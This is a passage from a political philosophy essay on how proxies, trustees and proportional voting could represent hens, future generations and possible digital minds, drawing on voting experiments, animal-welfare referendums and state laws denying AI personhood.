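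Better knowledge solves only part of the problem. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* (Setälä, 2024) distinguishes misrepresentation, which comes from ignorant or biased judgements about what future people need, from negligence, in which policymakers do not give those needs proper weight. A legislature could likewise understand what hens need and still give priority to low egg prices.

### Preferences that we help to make

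Even a proxy with perfect foresight would not always know what to ask for, because what people will want depends partly on what we do now. Suppose the assembly adopts the majority coalition's charter, which classes the settlement's animals as property. The settlers' grandchildren grow up with battery farms, and most see nothing wrong with the farms. A proxy who predicted this could have told the assembly that the grandchildren would approve. But they would also have approved of a ban on battery farms if they had grown up under one, so their approval is no reason to choose either charter. This problem would arise even if the same grandchildren were born in both cases, so it is separate from the non-identity problem.

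Breeders and programmers can shape preferences more directly. A breeder might produce hens that stay calm in small cages, and a company might train a digital mind to want nothing except its work. Proxies for the hens and the digital mind could then truthfully report that those they represent had no complaints.

Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that delegates and trustees both need constituents with fixed and knowable interests, but that representatives in ordinary politics portray their constituents in a certain way and try to get them to accept the portrayal. Critics call this sort of view a "normative dead end". If representatives help create the preferences they are supposed to serve, it is unclear why those preferences should carry any moral weight.

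Lisa Disch replies that we should examine the conditions in which people form their preferences, including who gets to make claims about them and what chance they have to respond. This works well for Emma, whose failure to complain counts for little because her owner edits her beliefs. The settlers' grandchildren are a harder case, because every generation teaches its children values. Disch's test could still favour a settlement where children hear the case against battery farms over one where nobody is allowed to make it. No conditions would let hens reflect on what breeders have done to them, so their proxy has to rely on some view of what makes a hen's life go well.

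### When two proxies disagree

Suppose a parliament seats two proxies for the wild deer in its forests. During a hard winter, one proxy asks the state to feed and vaccinate the deer because many are starving or sick. The other wants the state to stay out. She thinks wild animals do better when people leave them alone, and she expects feeding to produce a larger herd that will starve the following year.

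Research could narrow the disagreement about next year's herd. But the proxies may also disagree about whether a deer is better off with less pain or with less human management, and studying deer will probably not settle that. In a human constituency, an election would at least decide which of them could speak. Here parliament would have to decide, and a majority that dislikes spending money on deer has an obvious favourite. (A proxy for the wolves would complicate things further.)

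Future generations may not share a single position that someone could represent. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that different generations will probably want the costs of climate policy spread differently over time, and that people within each generation will disagree too. Setälä notes that politicians have invoked future generations to support goals that almost everyone shares, such as a habitable environment, and could equally invoke them to justify restoring an empire.

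A parliament could seat both of the deer's proxies and hear them argue. Someone would still have to decide about the hay, but the debate would at least stop either proxy from presenting a disputed theory of animal welfare as the deer's own opinion.

### Claims before an audience

Saward treats representation as a claim that people make, whether or not anybody elected them. In his scheme, a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is a portrait of a referent. For example, an animal charity (the maker) might present its director (the subject) to parliament (the audience) as standing for hens that are suffering and need rescue (the object). The referent is the actual hens. Saward says such a portrait is no closer to the real thing than a Rembrandt self-portrait was to Rembrandt. An egg producer could offer parliament a different portrait, of well-fed hens that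 are safe from foxes.

The scheme helps to explain how someone can become a spokesman without being elected. On Andrew Rehfeld's related account, a person becomes a representative when the relevant audience recognises them as one. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey apply this to *Minors Oposa*, a 1993 case in the Philippines in which children, represented by their parents, asked the Supreme Court to stop the government from issuing logging licences. The court let them sue for themselves, for their own generation and for generations to come. This recognition gave the children standing, but nobody from those later generations took part in it.

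In ordinary politics, the people someone claims to represent are usually in the audience and can answer back. Saward imagines one of them asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Hens and the unborn cannot ask this. In *Making Representations*, Saward says that a claim gains democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. If hens are the appropriate constituency, their proxy may be heard, but the hens cannot accept the proxy's claim. If parliament is the appropriate constituency, the majority approves the proxies who are supposed to hold it to account.

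Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, replace actual acceptance with hypothetical acceptance by asking whom future generations would accept as representatives if they could. They look for people whose knowledge and experience resemble those of future generations and who are motivated to act for them. They conclude that communities already suffering from climate change fit best. This is sensible for climate policy, since these communities have already experienced some of what is coming. It is less helpful where no living person has the relevant experience, as when the representatives must speak for hens.

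Santos Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, argues that future persons cannot be politically represented. In his view, representation creates a relationship in which one party has duties to another, but a spokesman for future persons has to invent the other party and could attribute any view to it. Anja Karnein similarly worries that spokesmen will use future generations as cover for their own agendas. Santos Campos would instead represent today's children properly, because many of their long-term interests overlap with those of people born after them. That may work for a few generations, but it would leave animals unrepresented.

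### Third parties and fiduciary duties

On the standard model, holding someone accountable means sanctioning them if they fail to meet their obligations without a justification or excuse. Weak people usually cannot sanction strong ones. In *Accountability in an unequal world*, Rubenstein (2007) proposes surrogate accountability, in which a third party imposes sanctions on behalf of those who lack the power to do so. Rubenstein thinks it can provide some of the benefits of standard accountability but is usually inferior to it.

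Some moral patients can never sanction their representatives, so the best available substitute may be for someone else, such as a court, to do it for them. A court could dismiss a hens' proxy who took money from an egg producer, and it would not need to consult the hens to see what was wrong. It would have more trouble with an honest proxy who misjudged what hens need, because the judges would have only the same evidence as the proxy. Who appoints the judges also matters, because a majority that appoints them might use them to remove a proxy for being too effective.

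Jane Mansbridge would put more effort into choosing representatives before they are appointed. In her selection model, people choose a representative who already has her own reasons to do what they want, and then rely less on threats. They still expect her to explain her decisions, and Mansbridge keeps some sanctions in a secondary role. The settlement's council of nine follows this model without the sanctions, since nobody can remove its members. Letting an outside court dismiss them for misconduct would help against corruption, but probably not against an honest mistake about the digital workers.

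When people cannot supervise those who act for them, the law can treat the person acting as a fiduciary, such as a trustee who manages a child's money, who must use the power for the beneficiary's good. Ohio State University's *A Fiduciary Conception of Democracy* applies this idea to the whole electorate. It argues that voters hold power on behalf of children, adults with severe mental disabilities and citizens not yet born. Voters owe these people the same vigilance that they give to their own interests, and the beneficiaries owe nothing in return.

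The essay allows that the class of beneficiaries could include foreigners or animals, but limits it to citizens. Its main reason for including the unborn is that our laws affect them and they cannot vote. This is equally true of hens, so the essay needs a further argument about citizenship to justify that limit.

A bigger problem is that the electorate competes with its own beneficiaries. Each barrel of oil present voters burn is one that later citizens will not have. We would expect a lawyer with such a conflict to step aside, but an electorate can't, and no court can hold it liable for breach of trust. The fiduciary idea may still change how conscientious people vote, but it needs an institution to enforce it on everyone else.

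Santos Campos also objects that guardians and trustees stand above those they protect, whereas representation requires a kind of equality. This objection seems serious for wards who will one day be competent adults, or who are like Emma, but much weaker for hens, which have no apparent interest in whether anyone looks down on them.

### Thompson's democratic trusteeship

Dennis Thompson bases his theory of representation on the premise that we cannot know most of what future citizens will want. He argues that present generations should act as trustees of the democratic process. They should try to make sure that later citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions, and leave the decisions themselves to those citizens. By competent control he means that a majority can form a settled and adequately informed judgement, which requires working institutions as well as the right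 to vote.

Thompson gives two versions of the principle. The less demanding one adapts John Locke's rule that a person may take land from the commons if "enough, and as good" remains for others. Under this version, we should leave later citizens at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as we have. Under the more demanding version, we should maximise their control up to the point where our own begins to shrink. Thompson acknowledges that this might be too demanding for earlier generations, and he does not choose between the two.

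Under either version, a trustee has less to guess. She need not know whether people in 2300 will prefer forests or farmland, only that they will need some way of deciding. The principle also avoids the non-identity problem, because it protects a process and does not depend on any particular person being worse off without it. It partly addresses the circularity of preferences too, since we will inevitably influence what our descendants value but can leave them able to argue about it and change course.

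One objection is that we don't know what kind of democracy future citizens will want. Thompson replies that the principle prescribes no particular form. Later citizens may want proportional representation or more referendums, and a present majority should leave such changes open as far as possible, including changes to how a majority is defined. Karnein raises a related problem for claims to protect future people's autonomy. Respecting autonomy normally means respecting whatever people prefer, and future people might prefer something other than self-government. Thompson could answer that they would still need a competent way to reach that decision, though this answer is weaker if they decide to give up that process permanently.

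The trustees would not be accountable to anyone they served. Thompson concedes this, but argues that if an office exists only to look after future citizens' democratic capacity, its duties can substitute for accountability to constituents. He cites research suggesting that roles change how people think and act. He would keep trustees out of the ordinary legislature, where members answer to living voters. His model is the Tribune of the Plebs in republican Rome, an office separate from ordinary politics that could veto laws to protect the common people. A modern version might be a commission or a citizens' assembly.

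He offers some possible powers, which he calls speculative gestures:

- Trustees could temporarily stop a measure that would seriously damage future democratic capacity, but an independent court would review the challenge and they could not overrule the legislature themselves.
- They could make governments publish "posterity impact statements" justifying any harm to that capacity, and report each year on whether citizens had gained or lost democratic control.
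- They could require compensation when officials failed to protect it. The money would go into a fund for repairs, such as correcting defects in a voting system.
- They could recommend a constitutional convention to loosen rules that earlier generations had made too hard to change.

Thompson worries that trustees might have too little power to help anyone, or enough to serve themselves. He thinks that in existing democracies they are more likely to be too weak. This fits the powers he lists, nearly all of which work through delay, publicity or other institutions. Those powers make his trustees much safer than the council of nine but also much easier to ignore.

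The principle also leaves a lot unprotected. A generation could empty the seas of fish and still pass on excellent parliaments. Damage bad enough to make society collapse would destroy democratic capacity too, but a poorer country with fewer fish can still hold good elections. Thompson does not say that we owe future people nothing else. He thinks principles of justice give some guidance, and offers trusteeship for the many questions where those principles give no answer or people disagree about them.

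### Trustees for beings who will never govern

Thompson's principle concerns citizens, and its rationale does not carry over easily to animals. He tells trustees to protect the power to choose, because later citizens will use it and we cannot choose well for them. Hens will never take over from their trustees, and we know more about some of hens' needs than about the political opinions of people in 2300. The older kind of trustee, who looks after the beneficiary's welfare directly, makes more sense for hens, but such a trustee faces all the problems of knowledge and rivalry that Thompson avoided.

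Trustees who protect later citizens' power to change the law could also help animals indirectly, because those citizens could improve the treatment of animals when they learn more or come to care more. Such trustees would object to both drafts of the settlement charter, since each puts some decisions beyond the reach of a later majority. But the hens benefit only if later settlers decide to help them, and hens that die before then get nothing.

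Trusteeship could even work against animals. Suppose the assembly put a ban on battery cages into the charter and made it very hard to repeal. The ban would limit what later majorities could decide, and they do not need it to govern themselves competently. One of Thompson's trustees would therefore seem to have good grounds for challenging it, even though it might help the hens more than anything else anyone had done.

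A looser analogy might suit wild animals. Deer do not govern themselves, but they choose where to feed and which other deer to follow. A trustee could try to preserve the habitat and abilities they need to make these choices, without deciding how they should live. That trustee would be siding with the proxy who wanted the state to stay out of the forest, which would not settle the dispute about the starving deer.

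Digital minds with abilities like Emma's fit Thompson's model better, because they could one day be citizens. He wants present majorities to leave room for later changes in how a majority is defined, and leaving room for new kinds of voter would be a natural extension. The assembly could do this by making the clause that classes its digital workers as property easy to repeal, without first deciding whether they feel anything. It would also have to stop owners from deleting or retraining these workers in the meantime, since otherwise none might remain to be admitted as voters.

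## How majorities treat those without a vote

Proxies and trustees would matter much less if voters already looked after beings who cannot vote. According to premise 2 of the dilemma, they do not, but this neglect could have several causes. Voters might not care about future people or hens, or they might care but be unwilling to pay much. They might also be willing to pay, while politicians or businesses keep their concern from becoming law. Guardians look like a natural remedy if voters are indifferent, but giving voters more direct control might help more if politicians and businesses are the obstacle.

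### Why politics looks only a few years ahead

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, trace political short-termism to what political actors know, what they want and what their institutions reward.

Part of the problem is ignorance. A government deciding whether to build flood defences for 2090 does not know how high the sea will be, what people will want by then, or whether later governments will maintain the walls. Giving uncertain benefits less weight is reasonable, and better forecasts would help. Other errors are harder to excuse. People respond more strongly to a vivid danger than to a statistical trend, and they overrate their ability to control risks. Voters can see how the economy did last year but know little about its future, so they tend to judge by the recent past. John and MacAskill suggest that officials may have assumed the new coronavirus would resemble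 SARS, instead of estimating its speed of spread and death toll from its own properties.

Better information about the long-term future would not change the decisions of someone who does not care about it. Political scientists broadly agree that political actors prefer a benefit sooner just because it is sooner, though they disagree about how strong this preference is. People also favour their own families, friends and communities, which disadvantages anyone born in 2300.

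Elections add to the problem because officials usually plan two to five years ahead and want results that voters can see and credit them for before the next election. Officials also gain by putting costs off. Official estimates of what a law will cost typically cover between a few years and a decade, so they leave out a cost that falls in year fifteen. Governments also have no good way to bind their successors. A voter who would happily pay a tax to protect her great-grandchildren may oppose it because she expects the next government to spend the money on something else. If many voters are like her, a government could neglect future people even though most of its citizens care about them.

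John and MacAskill also point out that politicians depend on firms for financial support, and that firms with short horizons press politicians to adopt short horizons too.

Democracies neglect hens for only some of the reasons they neglect future people. Partiality and business pressure affect both, as does the habit of ignoring what we do not see, since few voters ever look inside a battery farm. But a hen in a small cage is suffering now, and a law on cages could produce visible results before the next election, so a reform that made politicians think fifty years ahead might do nothing for hens.

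### Games with later generations

One way to measure how much voters would give up for people who come after them is to pay people to play a game in which they can take money from later players.

*Cooperating with the future*, published by Hauser, Rand and colleagues in *Nature* in 2014, describes a well-known game of this kind. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units worth money. Each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, the pool is gone and all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another. Players gain nothing by leaving units behind, because their successors cannot pay them back.

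When each player decided alone, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but this was not enough to preserve the pool. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four had a full pool to pass on, and no pool survived to the fourth generation.

Hauser and colleagues then ran the game with a vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and all of them received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools survived in every generation. The vote worked because most players did not want to take 20 each and empty the pool, and it let them restrain the few who did. A selfish majority could still have voted to empty it. The share of players choosing a fair amount also rose, to 88%. Some people will make a sacrifice only if others do too, and a binding vote guarantees that they will.

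The result held up fairly well when Hauser and colleagues made players give up more to preserve the pool. Lowering the limit on what a generation could safely take by 10 units cut the chance that a pool survived by about 15 percentage points. But the vote had to bind everyone. In another version, three players followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one.

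Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the experiment online with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Generations refilled the pool 87.5% of the time with voting and 16.7% without it. When players knew only that the limit lay somewhere between 30 and 50, the figures were 84.6% and 23.1%. Balmford and colleagues also took the choices of people who had not voted and applied the median rule to them afterwards. With a known limit, this raised the simulated success rate only from 19% to 33%, whereas people who knew they were voting reached 90%. So most of the improvement came from people behaving differently, and only a little from outvoting the greedy. (When the limit was uncertain, outvoting did more of the work.)

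*Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020) reports an experiment in which 144 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan voted in groups of three, with each group representing one generation in a sequence of six. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen, and taking the larger sum reduced what every later group could earn by 900 yen. In simulations built from the students' votes, groups chose the smaller sum only about 9% of the time, and in more than half of the sequences no group chose it.

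The difference probably comes from the design of the games. In Hauser's game, one greedy generation destroys everything, and most players wanted to prevent that. In the Kochi game, each greedy generation does limited damage, and most players took the larger sum. In both cases, voting gave the majority what it wanted. If real voters are similar, we should expect them to be better at preventing a catastrophe than at stopping a slow decline, such as the loss of soil or fish. The Kochi students were also more likely to choose the smaller sum if earlier groups had done so, which suggests that both restraint and greed can become customs.

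Voting might lead people to act less morally if they feel less responsible for what a group decides. *Voting and (im)moral behavior* describes experiments on this in which participants could take money from a donation to charity. The first two studies found no evidence that participants behaved worse when a vote decided the outcome.

These games are weak evidence about premise 2 in some respects. The sums are small; in Balmford's version, nobody could earn a bonus of more than a dollar. The "future generations" are other participants alive today. Every group missed its target when *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) spread the benefits of cooperation over several decades and many more people. The games also use direct votes, while most democracies elect representatives, and Balmford and colleagues cite research in which groups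 that elected representatives cooperated less. Still, the experiments count against the idea that people with a vote will always use it to plunder those who come later.

### What people say the law should do

The public support for protecting future people that Schmidt and Barrett call tentative comes from surveys by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter of more than 500 legal academics in the English-speaking world and more than 1,000 adults in the United States. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes how participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. On average, they wanted the law to protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did, or about as much as they thought it protects living people now.

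Martínez and Winter (2023) report in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* that participants wanted more protection for people in the far future, animals, the environment and artificial intelligence. The gap between the actual and desired levels was largest for people in the far future. Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about those future people, and the pattern held across gender and culture. Agreement across groups was less clear for the other beings in the study.

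Most of the legal academics thought such protection was feasible. About 75% agreed that law can predictably influence the world at least a hundred years from now, and 41% said the same of a thousand years.

Martínez and Winter conclude that legal protection for the long-term future has a "democratic mandate". This seems too strong, because participants didn't have to make trade-offs. They could give future people, living people, hens and rivers a score of 90 each without considering what anyone would have to give up to protect them. The answers do make it hard to maintain that voters think future people don't matter, but voters may care about them and still be unwilling to give up much.

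### Do autocracies do better?

If elections cause short-termism, rulers who do not face them might plan further ahead. The astrophysicist Martin Rees wrote that "only an enlightened despot" could push through the measures this century needs.

Roman Krznaric's openDemocracy article *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less* compares how democracies and autocracies treat future generations, using Jamie McQuilkin's Intergenerational Solidarity Index. The index scores 122 countries from 1 to 100 on how much they invest in or sacrifice for future generations. Democracies averaged 60 and autocracies 42. Of the 25 highest-scoring countries, 21 were democracies, and of the 25 lowest, 21 were autocracies. China, which admirers often praise for its long-range planning, came 25th, and Singapore came 41st. However, many democracies did not rank especially high, including Britain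 at 45th and the United States at 62nd.

The Intergenerational Solidarity Index is narrower than its name suggests. According to its *About the Index*, the indicators include forest cover, renewable energy, wealth inequality, national savings, child mortality and pupils per primary school teacher, with a penalty for producing fossil fuels. Most of these concern children already alive or the next few decades, and none concerns the treatment of animals. The index also aims to measure only what a nation does for its own future citizens, so a country could score well while harming people elsewhere.

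The comparison is also only a correlation. Rich countries can afford more teachers and are more likely to be democracies. The Intergenerational Solidarity Index's *Correlations* gives a similar warning about stable states, which also tend to score highly, because wealth may explain both the stability and the score. Hauser and colleagues found a similar association between democracy and sustainable energy policy in 128 countries, and it remained after they adjusted for income, inequality, literacy and corruption. That weakens the objection about wealth but does not show that democracy causes better policy.

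In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) studied more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019 and answered "probably not". They measured "long-term benevolence" using six expert ratings. Three concern public goods, equal education and equal health care. The others concern how political elites make decisions, such as whether they give reasons and respect counterarguments. Democracies scored higher by at least 0.85 of a standard deviation in every decade.

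Comparing averages could miss a few exceptionally benevolent autocrats. Economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, so autocracies include both economic miracles and disasters. Millemaci and colleagues found that benevolence does not follow this pattern. A larger share of democracies than of autocracies reaches any given level of benevolence. They infer that fast-growing autocracies probably grew because their rulers gained from growth, not because those rulers were unusually benevolent.

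A critic could object that respecting counterarguments is nearly part of democracy itself, so including it in the measure favours democracies. Millemaci and colleagues report that most of their results hold with a smaller set of ratings. They also accept that some unmeasured difference between countries might explain part of the gap. The choice of indicators also affects how individual countries rank. Singapore is 41st on McQuilkin's index, partly because it generates little renewable energy, but it is the only autocracy in Millemaci's top twenty for the 2010s.

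This evidence undermines the simplest argument for giving up elections, which is that rulers who don't face them will naturally take the long view. It doesn't refute premise 2, because democracies could treat future people better than autocracies do and still treat them badly. We also can't infer much from it about a council chosen for its concern for moral patients, since most autocrats never claimed such concern.

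### Hens on the ballot

For animals, we have better evidence than surveys, because voters in several places have decided directly how farmers may treat them.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Enough room for hens, veal calves and pregnant pigs to turn around | 63% |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Similar rules, plus a ban on selling eggs, veal and pork from farms that break them | 78% |
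| California, 2018 | Cage-free housing for hens, with a similar ban on sales | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | An end to factory farming within 25 years, with the same standards for imports | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | A ban on slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | An end to large factory farms in the county | 15% |

The successful measures are evidence that voters give animals some weight. Large majorities chose to make eggs and pork more expensive for the sake of hens and pigs, which had no vote. California's legislature had not done this for hens before 2008, nor had Massachusetts's before 2016.

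The measures that failed would have required bigger changes. The Swiss proposal would have held all livestock farming to roughly the standards of organic farms, and its opponents warned of higher food prices. The Denver measure would have closed the city's only slaughterhouse, which processed lambs. Voters could easily picture the workers who would lose their jobs, and the closure might have achieved little, since farmers could have sent their lambs elsewhere. Sonoma County is in California, so its voters seem unlikely to be exceptionally hostile to animals, but the measure there threatened their neighbours' farms. The statewide laws, by contrast, spread their costs over millions of shoppers, and many of the pig farmers who had to change their barns lived in other states and could not vote on them.

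Voters seem willing to give animals some weight, but not much when the costs are large or fall on people they know. Even this may slightly overstate their willingness, because campaigners choose what to put on the ballot and usually prefer proposals they think can win. The measures that passed show roughly what voters will accept, which falls short of what hens need, since a hen in a cage-free barn still has a short life in a crowded building.

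Voters' egg purchases are also puzzling. When Californians approved the 2008 measure against cages, fewer than one in ten eggs sold in the United States came from cage-free hens, so many people must have voted for the measure while buying eggs from caged hens.

One explanation is that a single vote almost never decides a referendum, so a voter can express a moral view at no cost, while a shopper who acts on it pays the higher price every week. On this account, purchases are the better guide to what people want, and referendums overstate their moral concern.

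The experiments suggest a kinder explanation. A shopper who switches to cage-free eggs pays more and helps very few hens, while her neighbours carry on as before. A law makes everyone switch, so she may be like the players in Hauser's game who held back only when a vote guaranteed that others would too. There are also more mundane reasons, such as cakes not being labelled with the kind of eggs they contain.

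Eggs became more expensive in California once the law took effect in 2015, yet three years later voters approved a stricter law by almost the same margin. This fits better with the explanation that they cared about the hens, since voters who were unwilling to pay more for eggs might have regretted supporting the first law. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the electorate had changed somewhat and shoppers may not have known why prices rose.

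### Laws about digital minds

Some legislatures have voted on the treatment of digital minds, though no electorate has yet done so. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US states whose legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that a Tennessee bill excluding AI from the legal definition of a "natural person" passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, and that the governor signed it in April 2026, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

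The laws differ in what they deny. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids any government body to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, land or astronomical objects. Idaho's law also covers nonhuman animals. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would also declare AI systems nonsentient, which is stranger than denying them personhood because a legislature can't settle by vote the factual question of whether a system can feel anything.

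The sponsors' motives make these votes less clear support for premise 2 than they may appear. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, says in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he also warns that a firm might blame a car crash on the software driving the car, and says the bill would stop this. According to News From The States, Representative Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, gives a similar reason and a religious one, that humans are made in the image of God and machines are not. These legislators considered AI systems and decided that they do not count, whereas the settlement's majority coalition classed its digital workers as property because nobody had a reason to do otherwise.

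A being without legal personhood can still have some legal protection. Hens are not legal persons in California, yet the law limits how farmers may confine them. A state with a law like Utah's could still make it a crime to torment a digital mind. Such a law would do more harm to someone like Emma, who could not own property or make contracts no matter how strong the evidence that she was conscious. A later majority could repeal these laws because they are ordinary statutes, although The Regulatory Review argues that they close the question permanently. The settlers could not repeal their charter.

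The public may be more open than the legislators. In a 2023 US survey by Anthis and colleagues, about one in five adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported banning it. Some supporters of a ban may have wanted to spare such systems from suffering, and others to avoid having to deal with the systems' claims.

Caviola and Saad asked their experts to forecast public opinion ten years after someone creates the first digital mind. The median forecast was that 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. Only one in ten experts expected a majority to support civil rights. The experts disagreed widely, particularly about protection from harm. Their median estimate of the chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious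 issues in US politics was 37.5%.

Some of them expected people to sympathise with systems that talk to them and seem to suffer, and to become more generous as they get richer. Others expected economic interests to get in the way, since much of the economy might depend on digital labour by then. Another consideration was that people might support protection without changing their behaviour, just as some condemn factory farms but still buy meat from them. If these guesses are right, digital minds might get roughly what hens got in California: a law against the worst treatment, but no control over their own lives.

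### Indifferent voters or organised interests

A parliament may ignore hens because its voters do. It may also have been captured, as political scientists call it, by egg producers, who care far more about cage laws than the average voter does and can afford to lobby against them.

Referendums offer a rough way to distinguish voters' indifference from legislative capture, because they let voters bypass the legislature. If voters approve a protection that their representatives would not pass, as they did for hens in California and Massachusetts, their own indifference cannot be the main obstacle. In Switzerland, the government and parliament opposed the factory farming initiative, and most voters agreed with them. Capture would explain part of the neglect in the two US states but does not seem necessary to explain the Swiss result.

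The test is imperfect, because organised interests campaign in referendums too. Farming and meat industry groups far outspent the campaigners in Denver and Sonoma County, while animal charities were well funded in California and Massachusetts. Spending probably changed some votes, but it seems unlikely to explain a result of 85% to 15%.

Capture could take a different form with digital minds. Caviola and Saad's experts raised the possibility that companies will train their systems not to ask for rights. Voters would then hear no complaints and might sincerely conclude that nothing was wrong. Egg producers can keep cameras out of their barns, but they have no comparable way to control what hens communicate. The personhood laws do not look like capture, since their sponsors say they are meant to stop companies from escaping blame.

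The evidence about future people is more indirect. Surveys and Hauser's game suggest that most people care about them to some extent, while the Kochi game suggests that many will accept a modest gain at their expense. Fossil fuel companies and other firms focused on the short term can exploit this willingness, but they did not create it.

This matters for the choice between majorities and guardians. An argument from democratic error, such as John Halstead's, is more persuasive if the error is the voters' own. Where capture is to blame, limits on lobbying or more referendums might help without taking power from anyone who has a right to it. Guardians would not necessarily be harder to capture. The settlement's council of nine would never need campaign money, but a company that wanted to keep its digital workers cheap would have only nine people to win over, and no election could remove them.

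## How much weight vast numbers should carry

If majorities neglect beings who have no vote, one remedy is to give each of them a vote, cast by a proxy. This doesn't settle how much each vote should count. A settler, a hen and a person born in 2300 have different amounts to gain or lose from a law, and some kinds of moral patient vastly outnumber others.

### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that democrats should replace the ideal of equal power with that of proportional power. Each person's power over a decision should depend on her stake in it, meaning how much the choice between the options matters to her interests. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give her a larger stake.

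Suppose a town of 100 people votes on moving its rubbish tip. Sixty residents would each gain one unit of well-being from a shorter drive, and forty would each lose three because the tip would be next to their homes. With equal votes, the move wins by 60 to 40. If each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake, it loses by 120 to 60, which seems fairer.

The principle that people should have power in proportion to their stakes fits many existing practices. Towns decide local matters, and nobody else gets a vote on what you believe or where you live. Equal votes make sense in a national election because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the principle shows people more respect than equal power does, since equal power lets people with little at stake overrule those with a lot at stake. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra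 votes, because knowledge does not by itself give anyone a right to represent other people's interests.

They also prove a simple theorem. If votes between two options are weighted by how much the choice affects each voter's interests, and everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the winning side's total gains exceed the other side's total losses. The vote therefore picks the option with the greater sum of interests. (The weights can also give priority to people who are badly off.) This rules out the cycles that can arise under ordinary majority rule, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

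Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we would still need to vote even if we could measure stakes this well, because the weights show how much people stand to gain or lose but not which option they would gain from. This argument works well for the town but poorly for hens. A hen's proxy has to judge both how much is at stake and which option is better, so the "vote" merely records an expert's calculation.

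When people cannot represent themselves, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give those people's share of power to whichever trustee is most likely to take correct account of their interests. They mention children, future generations and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and say that animals could be included. This changes little in a town with a few hundred children, but a great deal when those represented by trustees outnumber everyone else.

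### Eight billion against a hundred trillion

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates how many people the future will contain, to work out how much good we can do by improving it. It does not propose giving anyone a vote. Its most cautious estimate is 100 trillion people, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century.

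About 8 billion people are alive now. If 10^14 people will live in the future and every living and future person had an equal stake in a decision, the living would hold 8 × 10^9 ÷ (10^14 + 8 × 10^9) of the voting weight, or about 0.008%. In a parliament of 600 members, that is about a twentieth of one seat. Even if all 8 billion agreed, they could change the result only when the proxies for future people split almost exactly in half, so whoever casts the proxy votes would decide almost every result.

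Greaves and MacAskill also use a "low" estimate of 10^18 future people and a main estimate of 10^24, or 125 trillion for each person now living. These are expected numbers, calculated by multiplying the population of each possible future by its probability and adding the results, so huge but unlikely futures account for most of the total. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would add 10^32 people to the expected number. An electoral roll based on expected numbers would therefore consist almost entirely of people who will probably never exist.

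Philosophers dispute whether the expected number of future people is so large. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites David Thorstad's doubts but finds Richard Chappell's reply persuasive. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper shows that a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting a billion years, at ten billion lives per century, is enough to reach 10^14. But the living would lose their majority with far fewer future people. At that rate, as many people would be born in the next eighty years as are alive today.

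A better defence of the living is that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision, and most laws have little effect on people born thousands of years later. On the estimate of 10^14 future people, the living keep their majority if the average future person's stake is less than 1/12,500 of a living person's, which seems plausible for a sugar tax. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions fade over time, but argue that others could put the world into a lasting state, such as extinction or permanent rule by one regime. Under this principle, the living would therefore keep control of most everyday politics but lose control of the decisions that are hardest to undo.

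If the settlement's council of nine became the proxies for future people, they would hold 99.992% of the votes on any such decision and could take away the living settlers' rights by an ordinary majority vote. Full inclusion can thus produce rule by guardians even when nobody seizes power and the assembly follows the principle faithfully.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by letting the electorate as a whole represent future generations. Most voters have children or may yet have them, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it would be insulting, and perhaps self-fulfilling, to design institutions on the assumption that voters do not care about future people. But spreading a hundred trillion votes evenly over 8 billion people would give each person 12,501 votes instead of one, and election results would stay the same unless voters cast the extra votes differently from their own. In the Kochi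 experiment, most students took the larger sum at later groups' expense, which gives some reason to doubt that voters would do so.

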